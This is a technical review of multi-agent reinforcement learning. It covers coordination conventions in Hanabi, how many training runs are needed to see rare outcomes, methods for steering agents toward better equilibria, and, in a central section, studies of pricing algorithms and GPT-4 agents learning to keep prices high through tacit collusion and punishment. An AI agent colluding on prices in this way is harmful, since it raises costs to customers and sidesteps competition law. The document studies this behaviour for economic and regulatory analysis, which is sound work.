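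*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They earn 1 if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Self-play can settle on any lever, and all ten equilibria give the maximum reward. But if each run is equally likely to settle on any lever, agents from separate runs match only a tenth of the time.

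Now suppose that one of the levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play settles on one of the other nine, so agents from separate runs earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play, a training method that finds this solution. In every episode, it randomly relabels the game for each agent without changing the rules or payoffs. A convention such as "choose the third lever" then fails during training, because the third lever for one agent is a different lever for the other. The agents can recognise only the 0.9 lever under any labelling. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners and failed with others, while Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both.

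The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers often use for this purpose. Players must build five stacks in order, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25. They see everyone's cards except their own, which they learn about only from limited hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a typical convention from self-play, in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play its leftmost card. A partner from another run would not know this and might play the wrong card.

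Other-Play can relabel the colours in Hanabi because they are interchangeable, and Hu and colleagues found that this raised scores with independently trained partners. However, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents still scored only 17.36 when each player came from a different run, compared with 23.98 (standard error 0.03) in self-play.

The high self-play score and its small error show that each run learned to play the game almost perfectly. Self-play reward alone would therefore not reveal the problem, which appeared only when agents from different runs were paired.

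Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if a fixed, known policy had chosen them, so that the two cannot build up private meanings for their moves. This reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play scores much further, and repeating the procedure raised both scores together.

Agents that coordinate well across separate runs of one method may still coordinate poorly with other partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) paired game-playing programs written by AI coding agents with a Hanabi bot that follows conventions used by human players. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning scored 5.19 with the bot, and a program by the coding agent Fable scored 14.87. With a description of the bot's conventions, Fable's score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scored with copies of itself.

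Programs by different coding agents also worked together in two other cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai, where they beat the best reported cross-play baseline. A likely reason is that the models behind them were trained on similar human writing, so they tend to settle on the same obvious convention, whereas agents that start from random weights have no shared training to draw on.

Cross-play between seeds might still understate how much outcomes vary, since independent teams would also write their code differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this with Other-Play in Yokai. They made 22 implementations by varying details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They then dropped the 11 implementations whose agents played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play scores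 averaged 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations. For this method and game, varying the seed alone captured nearly all the variation that these details could cause.

### Sampling the outcomes

The number of runs determines which outcomes an experimenter is likely to see. If an outcome's basin of attraction holds a fraction p of the starting distribution, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When training is noisy, p is the chance that a run ends in that outcome. For p = 10%, five runs all miss the outcome 59% of the time, and thirty runs all miss it 4% of the time.

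| Chance of the outcome per run | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% | almost never |
| **16.1% (all-stag under replicator dynamics)** | 59% | 42% | 17% | 0.5% |
| **10%** | 73% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| **1%** | 97% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, an experimenter needs 29 runs if the outcome occurs with probability 10% and 299 if it occurs with probability 1%. Each run should use the same game and settings but a new initialisation seed, which fixes the networks' starting weights, and a new sampling seed, which fixes the random draws during training, such as exploratory actions and chance events in the game.

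A second set of runs can separate the two sources of path dependence. The experimenter takes, for example, ten sets of starting weights and trains each five times with different sampling seeds. Suppose that about half of all runs end in cooperation. If the starting weights decide the outcome, all five runs from the same weights will agree. If chance during training decides it, all five will agree only about 1/16 of the time, which is fewer than one of the ten sets on average. Results in between mean that both matter. The 50 runs are not 50 independent samples of the starting distribution, because they include only ten sets of starting weights.

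The next step is to plot every run as a separate point or line. If the gaps between runs are still shrinking when training stops, the experiment should continue. A run that is still changing should go through the earlier checks for cycles and chaos before it counts as having reached an end state.

The experimenter then sorts the end states by behaviour, such as how often each agent cleans, attacks or picks the last apple in a patch. Reward alone is not enough, because different conventions can earn the same score. The experimenter should choose the categories and thresholds before seeing the results, and check whether slightly different thresholds would change the counts. The categories should also record which agent does what, or two outcomes that differ only in which agent cleans and which free rides will look the same.

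Cross-play can reveal differences that these categories miss. In a game with a shared reward, if agents from different runs score as well together as they do in self-play, their conventions are compatible, and a group of such runs counts as one outcome. In a social dilemma, the experimenter has to look at each agent's return separately, since a defector may do very well against a cooperator from another run. Agents that have learned badly also score poorly in cross-play, so it helps to exclude them first, as Wolski and colleagues did. A forecaster should still report how many were excluded, because failing to learn is a possible outcome.

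The last step is to give an interval for each estimated probability. If three runs out of thirty end in some outcome, a standard 95% interval for its probability is about 2% to 27%. For the selfish learners in Cleanup, all ten runs matched, which gives an interval of 69% to 100%, so a second outcome could still occur in almost a third of runs. If no second outcome appears in five runs, an experimenter can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a second outcome with a probability above 45%. If none appears in thirty runs, that limit is about 9.5%.

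Cross-play scores need more care, because pairs that share a run are not independent. Eight runs make 28 pairs, and each run appears in seven, so one unusual run affects seven scores. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each seed in only one cross-seed pairing per implementation when they calculate errors. They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a handful of seeds can miss a whole cluster.

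In their experiment, one training run took up to nine hours on a single graphics processor. Thirty runs at that rate would take up to 270 hours, and the 299 needed for an outcome with a probability of 1% would take up to 2,691 hours.

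## A worked case: pricing algorithms

Simple programs take much less computation to train than deep networks. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained two Q-learners to set prices for competing firms. Each run took only a few seconds, so the team could do 1,000 runs at each setting. The learners usually ended up charging well above the competitive price. Researchers still disagree about why this happened and whether it would happen in a real market.

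Antitrust law mainly targets firms that agree on prices. It generally tolerates tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high just by watching and matching each other's prices. Pricing algorithms that learn to do this without communicating may therefore escape the law. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the law can still reach them, because the assumptions that justify tolerating tacit collusion between people don't hold for algorithms.

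### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make, and both set their prices at the same time in every period. The first firm's sales are

q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [1 + exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂))]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, give the two benchmarks. In the equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. If they maximised their joint profit, as a monopolist would, both would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 each. If these were the only two prices, a firm that undercut its rival would earn 0.368 and leave the rival 0.118, so the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

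Calvano and colleagues let each learner choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each learner has 225 states and 3,375 action values. It explores with probability exp(−βt) in period t. In the main experiment β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so exploration falls below 1% after about 1.15 million periods. The discount factor is 0.95. A run ends when neither learner's highest-valued price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which happened in nearly every run.

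They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% at the competitive outcome and 100% at the monopoly outcome. Over a grid of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the exploration decay rate β, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, so each firm earned about 44% more profit than under competition. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

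The gain was small when the learners had no memory, and it fell to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Both results are expected, because later punishment can do little to deter a price cut under these conditions. The coarse price grid alone can produce a gain of about 12%.

### The same learners at different prices

Behind the average gain of 85%, the runs in the main experiment ended in four ways.

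| How the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| **Both firms charge the same constant price** | 28% |
| **Each firm charges a different constant price** | 37% |
| **Prices repeat every two periods** | 24% |
| **Prices repeat in a longer cycle** | 12% |

Even in the runs that settled on one shared price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97, and each price accounted for less than 20% of these runs. A forecaster could therefore predict high prices with some confidence, but not the exact price or which firm would earn more. Siegieda (2026) criticises much of this literature for reporting only averages.

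The initial action values also affected the gain. It was lowest, though still above 70%, when those values were calculated for a rival that always charged the competitive price or used grim trigger. When all the initial values were very high, each price at first earned less than its estimated value, so the learners tried every price in turn without any random exploration. They then learned to collude almost perfectly.

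Calvano and colleagues also tried a form of cross-play with exploration turned off. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination had been specific to the original pairs. The new pairs then settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower gain than before.

Klein (2021) changed the timing in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* so that the firms take turns setting prices and each price lasts two periods. The products are identical, and the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Each learner responds only to its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs reached an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of these were at the monopoly price.

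With 25 prices, Klein found almost no equilibria. Most runs ended in a cycle in which the firms undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price. Within a run, the same firm always made this costly jump, and the other earned more. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the learners may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Economists reserve the term "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing price cuts. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of algorithms that had finished learning, forced one firm to cut its price for one period, and then let both firms follow their learned policies.

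The rival usually cut its price in the period after the forced cut, and both prices climbed back to their old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut lowered the first firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The learners never used grim trigger, which would have ended cooperation at the first exploratory price cut. Klein ran a similar test on the 241 runs at the monopoly price and also found a temporary price war that made the forced cut unprofitable.

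den Boer and colleagues showed that this pattern can appear without a collusive equilibrium. In their example, firms A and B can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price. Both charge the monopoly price, except that each charges the competitive price in the period after A alone has done so. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then recover, and A loses money overall if the discount factor is above 0.27. But A never responds to a cut by B, so B could undercut A forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. Forcing B to cut its price would have revealed this.

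The example shows that an experimenter should test a price cut by each firm, but it probably doesn't describe most of the original runs. The two learners start out identical, so if a cut by one is unprofitable in over 95% of runs, a cut by the other should be too. Both cuts would then be unprofitable in at least 90% of runs.

### Threats or poor exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023) studied learners that operate batteries in an electricity market and argued that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration. For example, if both learners happen to try a high price at the same time, each finds that it pays well. If exploration then fades too soon, neither discovers that it could earn more by undercutting the other. Lambin goes further in *Less than meets the eye* (2024), arguing that simultaneous experiments and slow updating produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments,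 which do not cause each other.

Calvano and colleagues checked whether a firm had failed to explore by calculating its best reply to its rival's final policy. The learners were small enough to do this exactly, without retraining. In the main experiment, both firms were playing a best reply in about half of the runs, at least in the states they visited. Across all runs, a firm could have gained only about 0.2% on average by switching to its best reply.

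Undercutting a high price brings an immediate gain, so if a firm can't raise its discounted profit by undercutting, the rival's later response must cancel that gain. The high prices in about half of the runs therefore depend on punishment, and poor exploration alone can't explain them. But this calculation describes the final policies, and doesn't show that the threat of punishment made prices rise during training.

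den Boer and colleagues applied a stricter test to the version with two prices, where a policy has to be the best reply in all four states. About 41% of runs ended with both firms using win-stay, lose-shift, 2% with grim trigger, 4% with permanent competition and 53% at no equilibrium. Both firms charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so at least two-fifths of that time came from runs without a collusive equilibrium.

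*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) indirectly supports the punishment account. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, and the theory of collusion predicts how prices should respond to that temptation. In the study, Q-learners that could observe demand set prices in the predicted pattern.

### How long is too long?

Learning took 850,000 periods on average with settings in the middle of the grid, or about 590 days if the firms changed prices once a minute. Den Boer and colleagues point out that at a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to its discounted profit. During those 165 periods, the learners choose almost every price at random. The gains from collusion come later, so they add almost nothing to the discounted profit each firm is trying to maximize.

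Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. The results from the rematched pairs suggest that such training would help, but that the programs would have to relearn much of the coordination when they faced the real rival.

The discount factor is also unrealistic for short periods. At 0.95 per minute, a firm would value profit an hour away at only 5% of profit now. A real firm would have a discount factor much closer to 1, which would make the later gains matter. But den Boer and colleagues found that Q-learning works badly with discount factors that high. In the two-price game, the share of runs at a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, even when exploration faded ten times more slowly. They add that if someone has to tune the settings until collusion is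 profitable, the programs haven't learned to collude autonomously.

The time objection is a stronger reason to doubt that firms would choose these learners than to worry less about customers. Customers pay the higher price once learning is over, even if the firms' objective gives little weight to that period.

### Other settings and other algorithms

den Boer and colleagues also varied how quickly exploration fades in the two-price game.

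| β | Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium at period | Runs ending at grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **10⁻⁶** | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| **10⁻⁵** | 123,086 | 54% |
| **10⁻⁴** | 12,309 | 46% |
| **10⁻³** | 1,231 | 16% |
| **10⁻²** | 123 | 1% |

Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium here only when the exploration rate is below about 29%. Even then, the firms learn it only if they happen to explore the high price together often enough, and close enough in time, for both to prefer it. This rarely happens if exploration fades too quickly, so faster learning leads to less collusion.

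Prices also depend on the information learners use in each update. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices became competitive when learners updated the value of every price after each period, using what each would have earned. Learners that updated only the price they had charged ended up with high prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that the difference comes from how the learners explore, and that those that update one price at a time learn genuine collusion if they explore at random. They also noted that the high prices in the study by Asker and colleagues couldn't be collusion, because learners that ignore past prices cannot punish price cuts.

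High prices can emerge even when the programs ignore their rivals. Hansen, Misra and Pai found in *Algorithmic Collusion* that such programs' long-run prices were competitive when price experiments gave noisy results, but could reach the monopoly level when the results were clear.

More capable rivals may disrupt these outcomes. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that in the original experiments both firms start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and list of prices. It argues that such synchronisation would seem to require an explicit agreement. Firms that buy the same software might come close to it without an agreement, but a prediction based on two identical learners is much less reliable when the firms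 use different programs.

### Which outcomes are stable under learning

Simulations show where particular learners went, but not which other outcomes they could have reached. Possnig, in *Deep Learning to Collude*, approaches this mathematically for a broad class of learners that choose prices on a continuous scale. If x lists every firm's price in every state, each update has the form

x ← x + αₙ [F(x) + error + noise]

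where F(x) is the average direction of learning and αₙ is the step size. The steps shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, while the sum of their squares is finite. The noise then averages out, and in the long run learning follows the differential equation

dx/dt = F(x)

An equilibrium is stable if small deviations from it die out under this equation. For example, suppose two firms gradually move towards their best replies, and raising one firm's price by 1 raises the other's best reply by s. If x and y are now the two prices' distances from equilibrium, then

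dx/dt = sy − x
dy/dt = sx − y

The sum x + y changes at the rate (s − 1)(x + y), and the difference x − y at the rate −(s + 1)(x − y). Both shrink to zero if s is between −1 and 1. At s = 1.5 the sum grows, so the equilibrium is unstable.

Possnig proved that learning has a positive probability of reaching a stable equilibrium, or a point close to it if the learners' estimates are slightly biased, and that it never converges to an unstable one. This rules out some of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. But a positive probability could be 1% or 99%, so Possnig's result doesn't give the probability of high prices.

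A 2026 result by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues has the same limitation. According to Martucci and colleagues, it shows that Q-learning and gradient-based learning converge locally to strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone does worse, in repeated games where players remember a limited number of rounds. Learners that start close enough to such an equilibrium will reach it, whether its prices are competitive or collusive. The result does not give the size and shape of the basins of attraction, and so does not give the odds of each outcome. Martucci and colleagues' formulas give these only for a simplified prisoner's dilemma, where gradual updates alone can shift the odds in either direction.

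### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the years 2016 to 2019 in a 2020 working paper, published in a journal in 2024. They couldn't observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. According to Klein's summary of the working paper, margins rose at stations with local competitors. Where two competing stations both adopted the software, margins rose gradually, by 28% on average.

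A gradual rise fits the idea that the programs learned to keep prices high, but the researchers couldn't inspect the software or force a price cut. The 28% is also an average, so it doesn't show whether similar markets reached different outcomes.

Language models could avoid the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents play a similar pricing game. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they didn't have to discover by trial and error that price wars are costly. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, which shows that instructions can influence which outcome such agents reach. The experiment doesn't establish how often today's much more capable models would reach the same outcome, or what would happen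 if different models with different instructions competed.

### What a regulator should measure

Most of these studies report the chance that learners end up at high prices, which is a reasonable measure if the learners stop exploring. For learners that keep exploring, Meylahn and Schäfer argue for measuring the share of time spent at high prices, since the harm to customers depends on how long prices stay high.

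The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same market. When exploration faded in the two-price game, 43% of runs ended at a collusive equilibrium. With a constant 10% exploration rate, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula gives a critical discount factor of 1.56 for this game, so it predicts competition will be more stable than cooperation at any discount factor. Den Boer and colleagues' simulation with the same constant rate also produced much less collusion.

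A regulator should therefore measure the share of time at high prices over a stated period, starting when the firms first use the programs. This share depends on both the chance of reaching high prices and the time it takes. If 60% of pairs reach high prices after two years and stay there, and the rest never reach them, the average share over the first five years is 0.6 × 3/5, or 36%. To estimate the harm, the regulator also needs to know how far prices rise and how much customers buy.

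Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated market. The rematching experiment shows that such a test should use programs that compete with each other in the real market, with their learned values intact. A regulator who instead paired one of them with an unfamiliar rival would at first have seen a profit gain of about 20%, compared with 85% for the original pair.

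## Steering the outcome through exploration, update rules and rewards

A trainer who expects a group of agents to reach a poor outcome can try to change that outcome without modelling how each agent will respond to the others' learning. The trainer can move the point where learning starts, change the learning rule (which changes the basins of attraction), or change the rewards (which changes the game). Which of these works depends on why the agents miss the better outcome.

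### The climbing game

The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, is a standard test. Both agents receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent picks B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent picks C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (A, A), but independent learners usually miss it. At first, both agents choose roughly at random, so one agent earns an average of −6.33 from A, −5.67 from B and 1.67 from C (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*). Its partner's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so both learn to prefer C. Once the partner mostly picks C, the first agent earns 6 from B and 5 from C, so it switches to B. The partner then earns 7 from B and 6 from C, so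 it switches too. They stay at (B, B) because an agent that tries A alone earns −30.

This failure is known as relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges A by its average payoff against partner behaviour that won't last. The agents need help only to reach (A, A). Once both have settled on A, it remains the best choice for each even if each takes a random action in a fraction ε of rounds, provided ε is below about 52%.

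Reducing exploration over time is one remedy, especially in large groups. If each of ten agents explores in 10% of rounds, at least one explores in 65% of rounds. But if the agents move to B before exploration fades, they stay there. Even after Matignon and colleagues tuned the exploration schedule for ordinary Q-learning by trial and error, only 16% of 500 runs ended at (A, A). They also found that changing a single setting of the schedule could make a successful experiment fail.

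### Exploration that never stops

Permanent exploration lets agents leave a bad equilibrium, but it can also favour a bad one. Garrido-Merchán shows this with log-linear learning in the stag hunt where a lone stag hunter earns 1. One agent at a time revises its action, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(payoff/T), where the payoff is computed against the partner's current action.

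| Temperature T | Time at all-stag (4 each) | Time at all-hare (3 each) |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 26% | 43% |
| **0.5** | 12% | 85% |
| **0.1** | 0.005% | 99.995% |

As the noise fades, the agents settle on all-hare, the equilibrium worth 3, rather than the one worth 4, because the rule favours the profile with the highest potential. More training or a larger network would not change this.

In the climbing game, the same rule favours the best outcome. When agents share one reward, that reward is a potential, so (A, A) has the highest potential. At T = 1, the pair would spend about 97% of its time there in the long run. But starting from (B, B), the pair needs about 3,300 revisions on average to reach (A, A) at T = 1, and about 2.8 million at T = 0.5. The rule also requires each agent to know what every action would earn against its partner's current action, which an independent learner doesn't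 know.

### Forgiving a partner's mistakes

Optimistic initialisation changes only the starting point. Suppose a Q-learner in the climbing game starts with every estimate at 11 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first time it picks A while its partner picks B, its estimate for A falls to 6.9. A second mismatch lowers it to 3.2, and a third takes it below zero. High initial values make the agents try A, but give them only a few chances to try it together.

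Optimistic updating lasts longer because it changes the learning rule. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent raises an estimate after a better result but never lowers it. Its estimate for A reaches 11 the first time the pair picks A together, and later penalties don't lower it. An agent also keeps its current choice until it finds a strictly better one, so when several joint actions are equally good, the two agents don't pick actions from different ones. The method provably finds an optimal joint policy in shared-reward games with deterministic rewards and transitions.

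Optimistic learning breaks down when rewards are random. Suppose (B, B) yields 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always yielding 7. The average is unchanged, but an optimistic agent bases its estimate of B on the 14 and so ranks B above A. In Matignon and colleagues' tests, this change cut the success rate from 100% to 7%.

Hysteretic learning is a compromise, with a learning rate α for good surprises and a smaller rate β for bad ones:

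Q ← Q + α(r − Q) if r ≥ Q
Q ← Q + β(r − Q) if r < Q

Against a partner that picks at random, the estimate for A settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

α(11 − Q) = β(Q + 30) + βQ

If β is a tenth of α, the agent's estimates settle at 6.67 for A, 4.76 for B and 4.17 for C, and A now looks best to both agents. By the same calculation, both agents prefer A only if β is below about 14% of α. When the reward for (B, B) is either 14 or 0, β must also be above about 7% of α, or the occasional 14 will make B look best to one of them. The range that works is narrow, and the trainer may not know the payoffs needed to find it in advance.

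Lenient learning varies the amount of forgiveness over time. Each action has its own temperature τ, and the agent ignores a disappointing result with probability

1 − exp(−Kτ)

where K is a constant. The temperature falls each time the agent uses the action. With K = 1, the agent ignores about 86% of disappointing results at τ = 2 and about 10% at τ = 0.1. It begins as an optimist and ends by averaging, ideally after its partner has stopped choosing at random.

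A fourth method, recursive FMQ, tracks how often an action yields its best reward so far. If this happens a fraction F of the time, the agent values the action at F times the best reward plus (1 − F) times the average. For a pair that always plays the noisy (B, B), that value is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5, just below the 11 for (A, A). The table shows how often each method found the best joint action.

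| Method | Fixed rewards | Only (B, B) is noisy | All rewards are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Q-learning** | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| **Optimistic updating** | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| **Hysteretic learning** | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| **Recursive FMQ** | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ did best, but it works only in single-state games. Matignon and colleagues left out lenient learning because they found it too difficult to tune.

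### The same problem with deep networks

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) turned the climbing game into a task with many steps. Two firefighters each pick up an explosive device, an extinguisher or a fire blanket, which correspond to actions A, B and C, and then go to a fire together. They can't change equipment during an episode. They can see each other choose in only one of the two layouts.

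With fixed rewards, hysteretic learners usually found the best combination when β was half of α, but drifted towards the fire blanket when β was 90% of α. (The 14% limit doesn't apply here, because the penalties are milder and exploration fades.) The optimism that helped with fixed rewards drew some learners to worse equipment when rewards were noisy. Lenient learners did better, but they struggled when all rewards were noisy and the firefighters chose alone. Lucky rewards misled them if they stayed lenient for long, and a partner's mistakes misled them if they stopped early.

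Letting the agents see each other's choices often helped. This changes the game rather than the learning rule, because the second firefighter can match the first one's choice. At high values of β, hysteretic learners found the best combination in many runs when they could see each other's choices, but in only two runs when they couldn't.

Palmer and colleagues' own method keeps a range of normal rewards for each type of equipment and discards episodes whose rewards fall below it. The agent can then average over lucky and unlucky rewards without including most of the penalties for mismatched choices. The method usually found the best combination in both layouts. However, the trainer has to tell the agent which episodes count as the same choice, and the method assumes that a mismatch gives a lower reward than the worst result of a coordinated choice.

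### Rules designed to select an equilibrium

Forgiving learners help in games with a shared reward. For other games, economists and control theorists have designed rules that provably favour a chosen kind of outcome. Most of these rules are for one-shot games, but Zhang and colleagues extend them to games with states and a fixed number of stages. A critic estimates the long-run value of every joint action in each state, and the agents then apply a one-shot rule in that state, using those values as payoffs.

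Which outcome the agents reach depends on their update rule. If the game has a potential function, log-linear learning selects the policy with the highest potential. Another rule gives each agent a mood, either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another. A discontent agent picks an action at random. After any change in the joint action, an agent with reward r (on a scale from 0 to 1) is content with probability ε^(1−r) and discontent otherwise. For an agent that is already discontent, the same draw happens every round, even if the joint action hasn't changed.

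Dividing the rewards in the usual stag hunt by 4 gives 1 for all-stag and 0.75 for all-hare. With ε = 0.01, two discontent agents that both hunt stag become content immediately. If they both hunt hare, the chance that both become content is only 10%, so their random search is much more likely to stop at stag. As ε shrinks, this rule selects the joint policy with the highest total reward, even if it isn't an equilibrium. A third rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total reward, if a suitable one exists.

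Zhang and colleagues tested the first two rules on a two-stage stag hunt, changing nothing else about the algorithm. In this game, each agent earns 3.75 if both hunt stag twice and 1 if both hunt hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, play concentrated on hare under log-linear learning and on stag under the mood rule.

These guarantees require every agent to observe the others' actions and store a value for each joint action. With ten agents and two actions each, that is 1,024 values per state instead of 2. The guarantees also hold only in the limit, as learning continues forever and noise goes to zero, and Zhang and colleagues give no rate of convergence. The mood rule requires c to be at least the number of agents, so with ε = 0.01 a content agent experiments at most once in 10,000 rounds in a pair and once in 10²⁰ rounds in a group of ten.

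The hypothesis-testing rule of Yang and Wu, which selects all-stag in the usual stag hunt, works in any finite one-shot game but is also slow. When an agent's belief passes the test, the agent still replaces it with probability ξ^f(u). With f(u) = u and ξ = 0.1, an agent at all-hare therefore draws a new belief about once in 1,000 testing periods. By Yang and Wu's formula, each period must last about 7,600 rounds for the test to detect errors that exceed the tolerance by 0.1. Two agents at all-hare would then wait roughly 3.8 million rounds before either drew a new belief.

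An agent can also change this rule to favour itself. In Yang and Wu's version of the battle of the sexes, the players earn 2 and 1 at the opera, 1 and 2 at the football, and nothing if they go to different events. If both players use f(u) = u, the two outcomes are equally stable. If the second player subtracts 0.1 from its f, the lower of the two players' values falls to 0.9 at the opera but remains 1 at the football, so in the limit the pair spends nearly all its time at the football.

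Leonardos and Piliouras found the opposite in their battle of the sexes game, where play settled on the outcome preferred by the agent that explored less. The difference is that their agents explored on a schedule, regardless of their rewards, whereas Yang and Wu's agents explored more when they earned less. If different companies own the agents, each company has a reason to make its own agent harder to satisfy than the others.

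### Changing the rewards

Some changes to rewards leave the equilibria alone. Potential-based shaping adds

γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

to an agent's reward when the state changes from s to s′, where Ψ is any score for states. A trainer might, for example, give robots a higher score near a place where they need to meet. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for a term that depends on the first state and, if the run ends, the last. If the final score is zero, the bonuses don't change which policy is better from a given start. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2011 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that such bonuses preserve the set of Nash equilibria, although they can change which one the agents reach. In a game with a single state, the bonus is the same for every action, so it can't help with the stag hunt.

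A difference reward is the team's reward minus what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action. It helps each agent learn its own contribution, but doesn't solve the coordination problem in the climbing game. With C as the default, the agent's averages against a random partner become −8 for A, −7.33 for B and 0 for C. Each is 1.67 lower than under the team reward, so C still looks best.

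Prosocial rewards change the game. Suppose each stag hunter receives 1 − w times its own reward plus w times its partner's. Hunting stag then beats hunting hare by

4p + 3w − 3

where p is the partner's probability of hunting stag. The threshold for preferring stag falls from 3/4 to 3(1 − w)/4, and stag becomes risk-dominant once w exceeds 1/3. At w = 1/2, the stag basin under plain gradient ascent grows from 12.5% to about 72% of starting points, and now includes agents that start by choosing at random. If only one of the two agents has the new reward, the basin covers about 38% and doesn't include that start. According to Wei and colleagues, Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that prosocial rewards make a good equilibrium more likely in stag hunts with and without states.

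Making agents moderately prosocial can create a new equilibrium selection problem. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 puts weight w on the other's payoff and 1 − w on its own. Cooperating is the better reply to a defector when w exceeds 1/5, but it is the better reply to a cooperator only when w exceeds 2/5. Between these values the game is chicken, which has two pure equilibria instead of one. Above 2/5, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán argues that researchers who change the rewards in this way should report that they have changed the problem, not that they have found a faster way to solve it.

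Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues used in Cleanup and Harvest, has a weaker effect in the stag hunt. In its basic form, it subtracts e times the shortfall when an agent earns less than its partner, and g times the excess when it earns more. The threshold becomes

(3 + 3e)/(4 + 3e + 3g)

In a stag hunt, an agent does better hunting stag only if the probability that its partner does too exceeds a threshold. Dislike of falling behind raises this threshold, because a lone stag hunter earns less than its partner, while dislike of being ahead lowers it. If the two dislikes have equal weights (e = g), the threshold falls as the weights grow but stays above 1/2, so hare remains risk-dominant.

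Wei and colleagues' reward combines concern for others with a preference for equality. With equal weights for two agents whose returns R₁ and R₂ are positive, it is

(½R₁^ρ + ½R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average, which is 50 whether the returns are 83 and 17 or 50 each. At ρ = −1, the unequal pair scores 28 and the equal pair still scores 50. This penalty for inequality helps explain why both agents cleaned the river in most runs with this kind of reward, but not when they shared the average. The method requires agents to know one another's returns.

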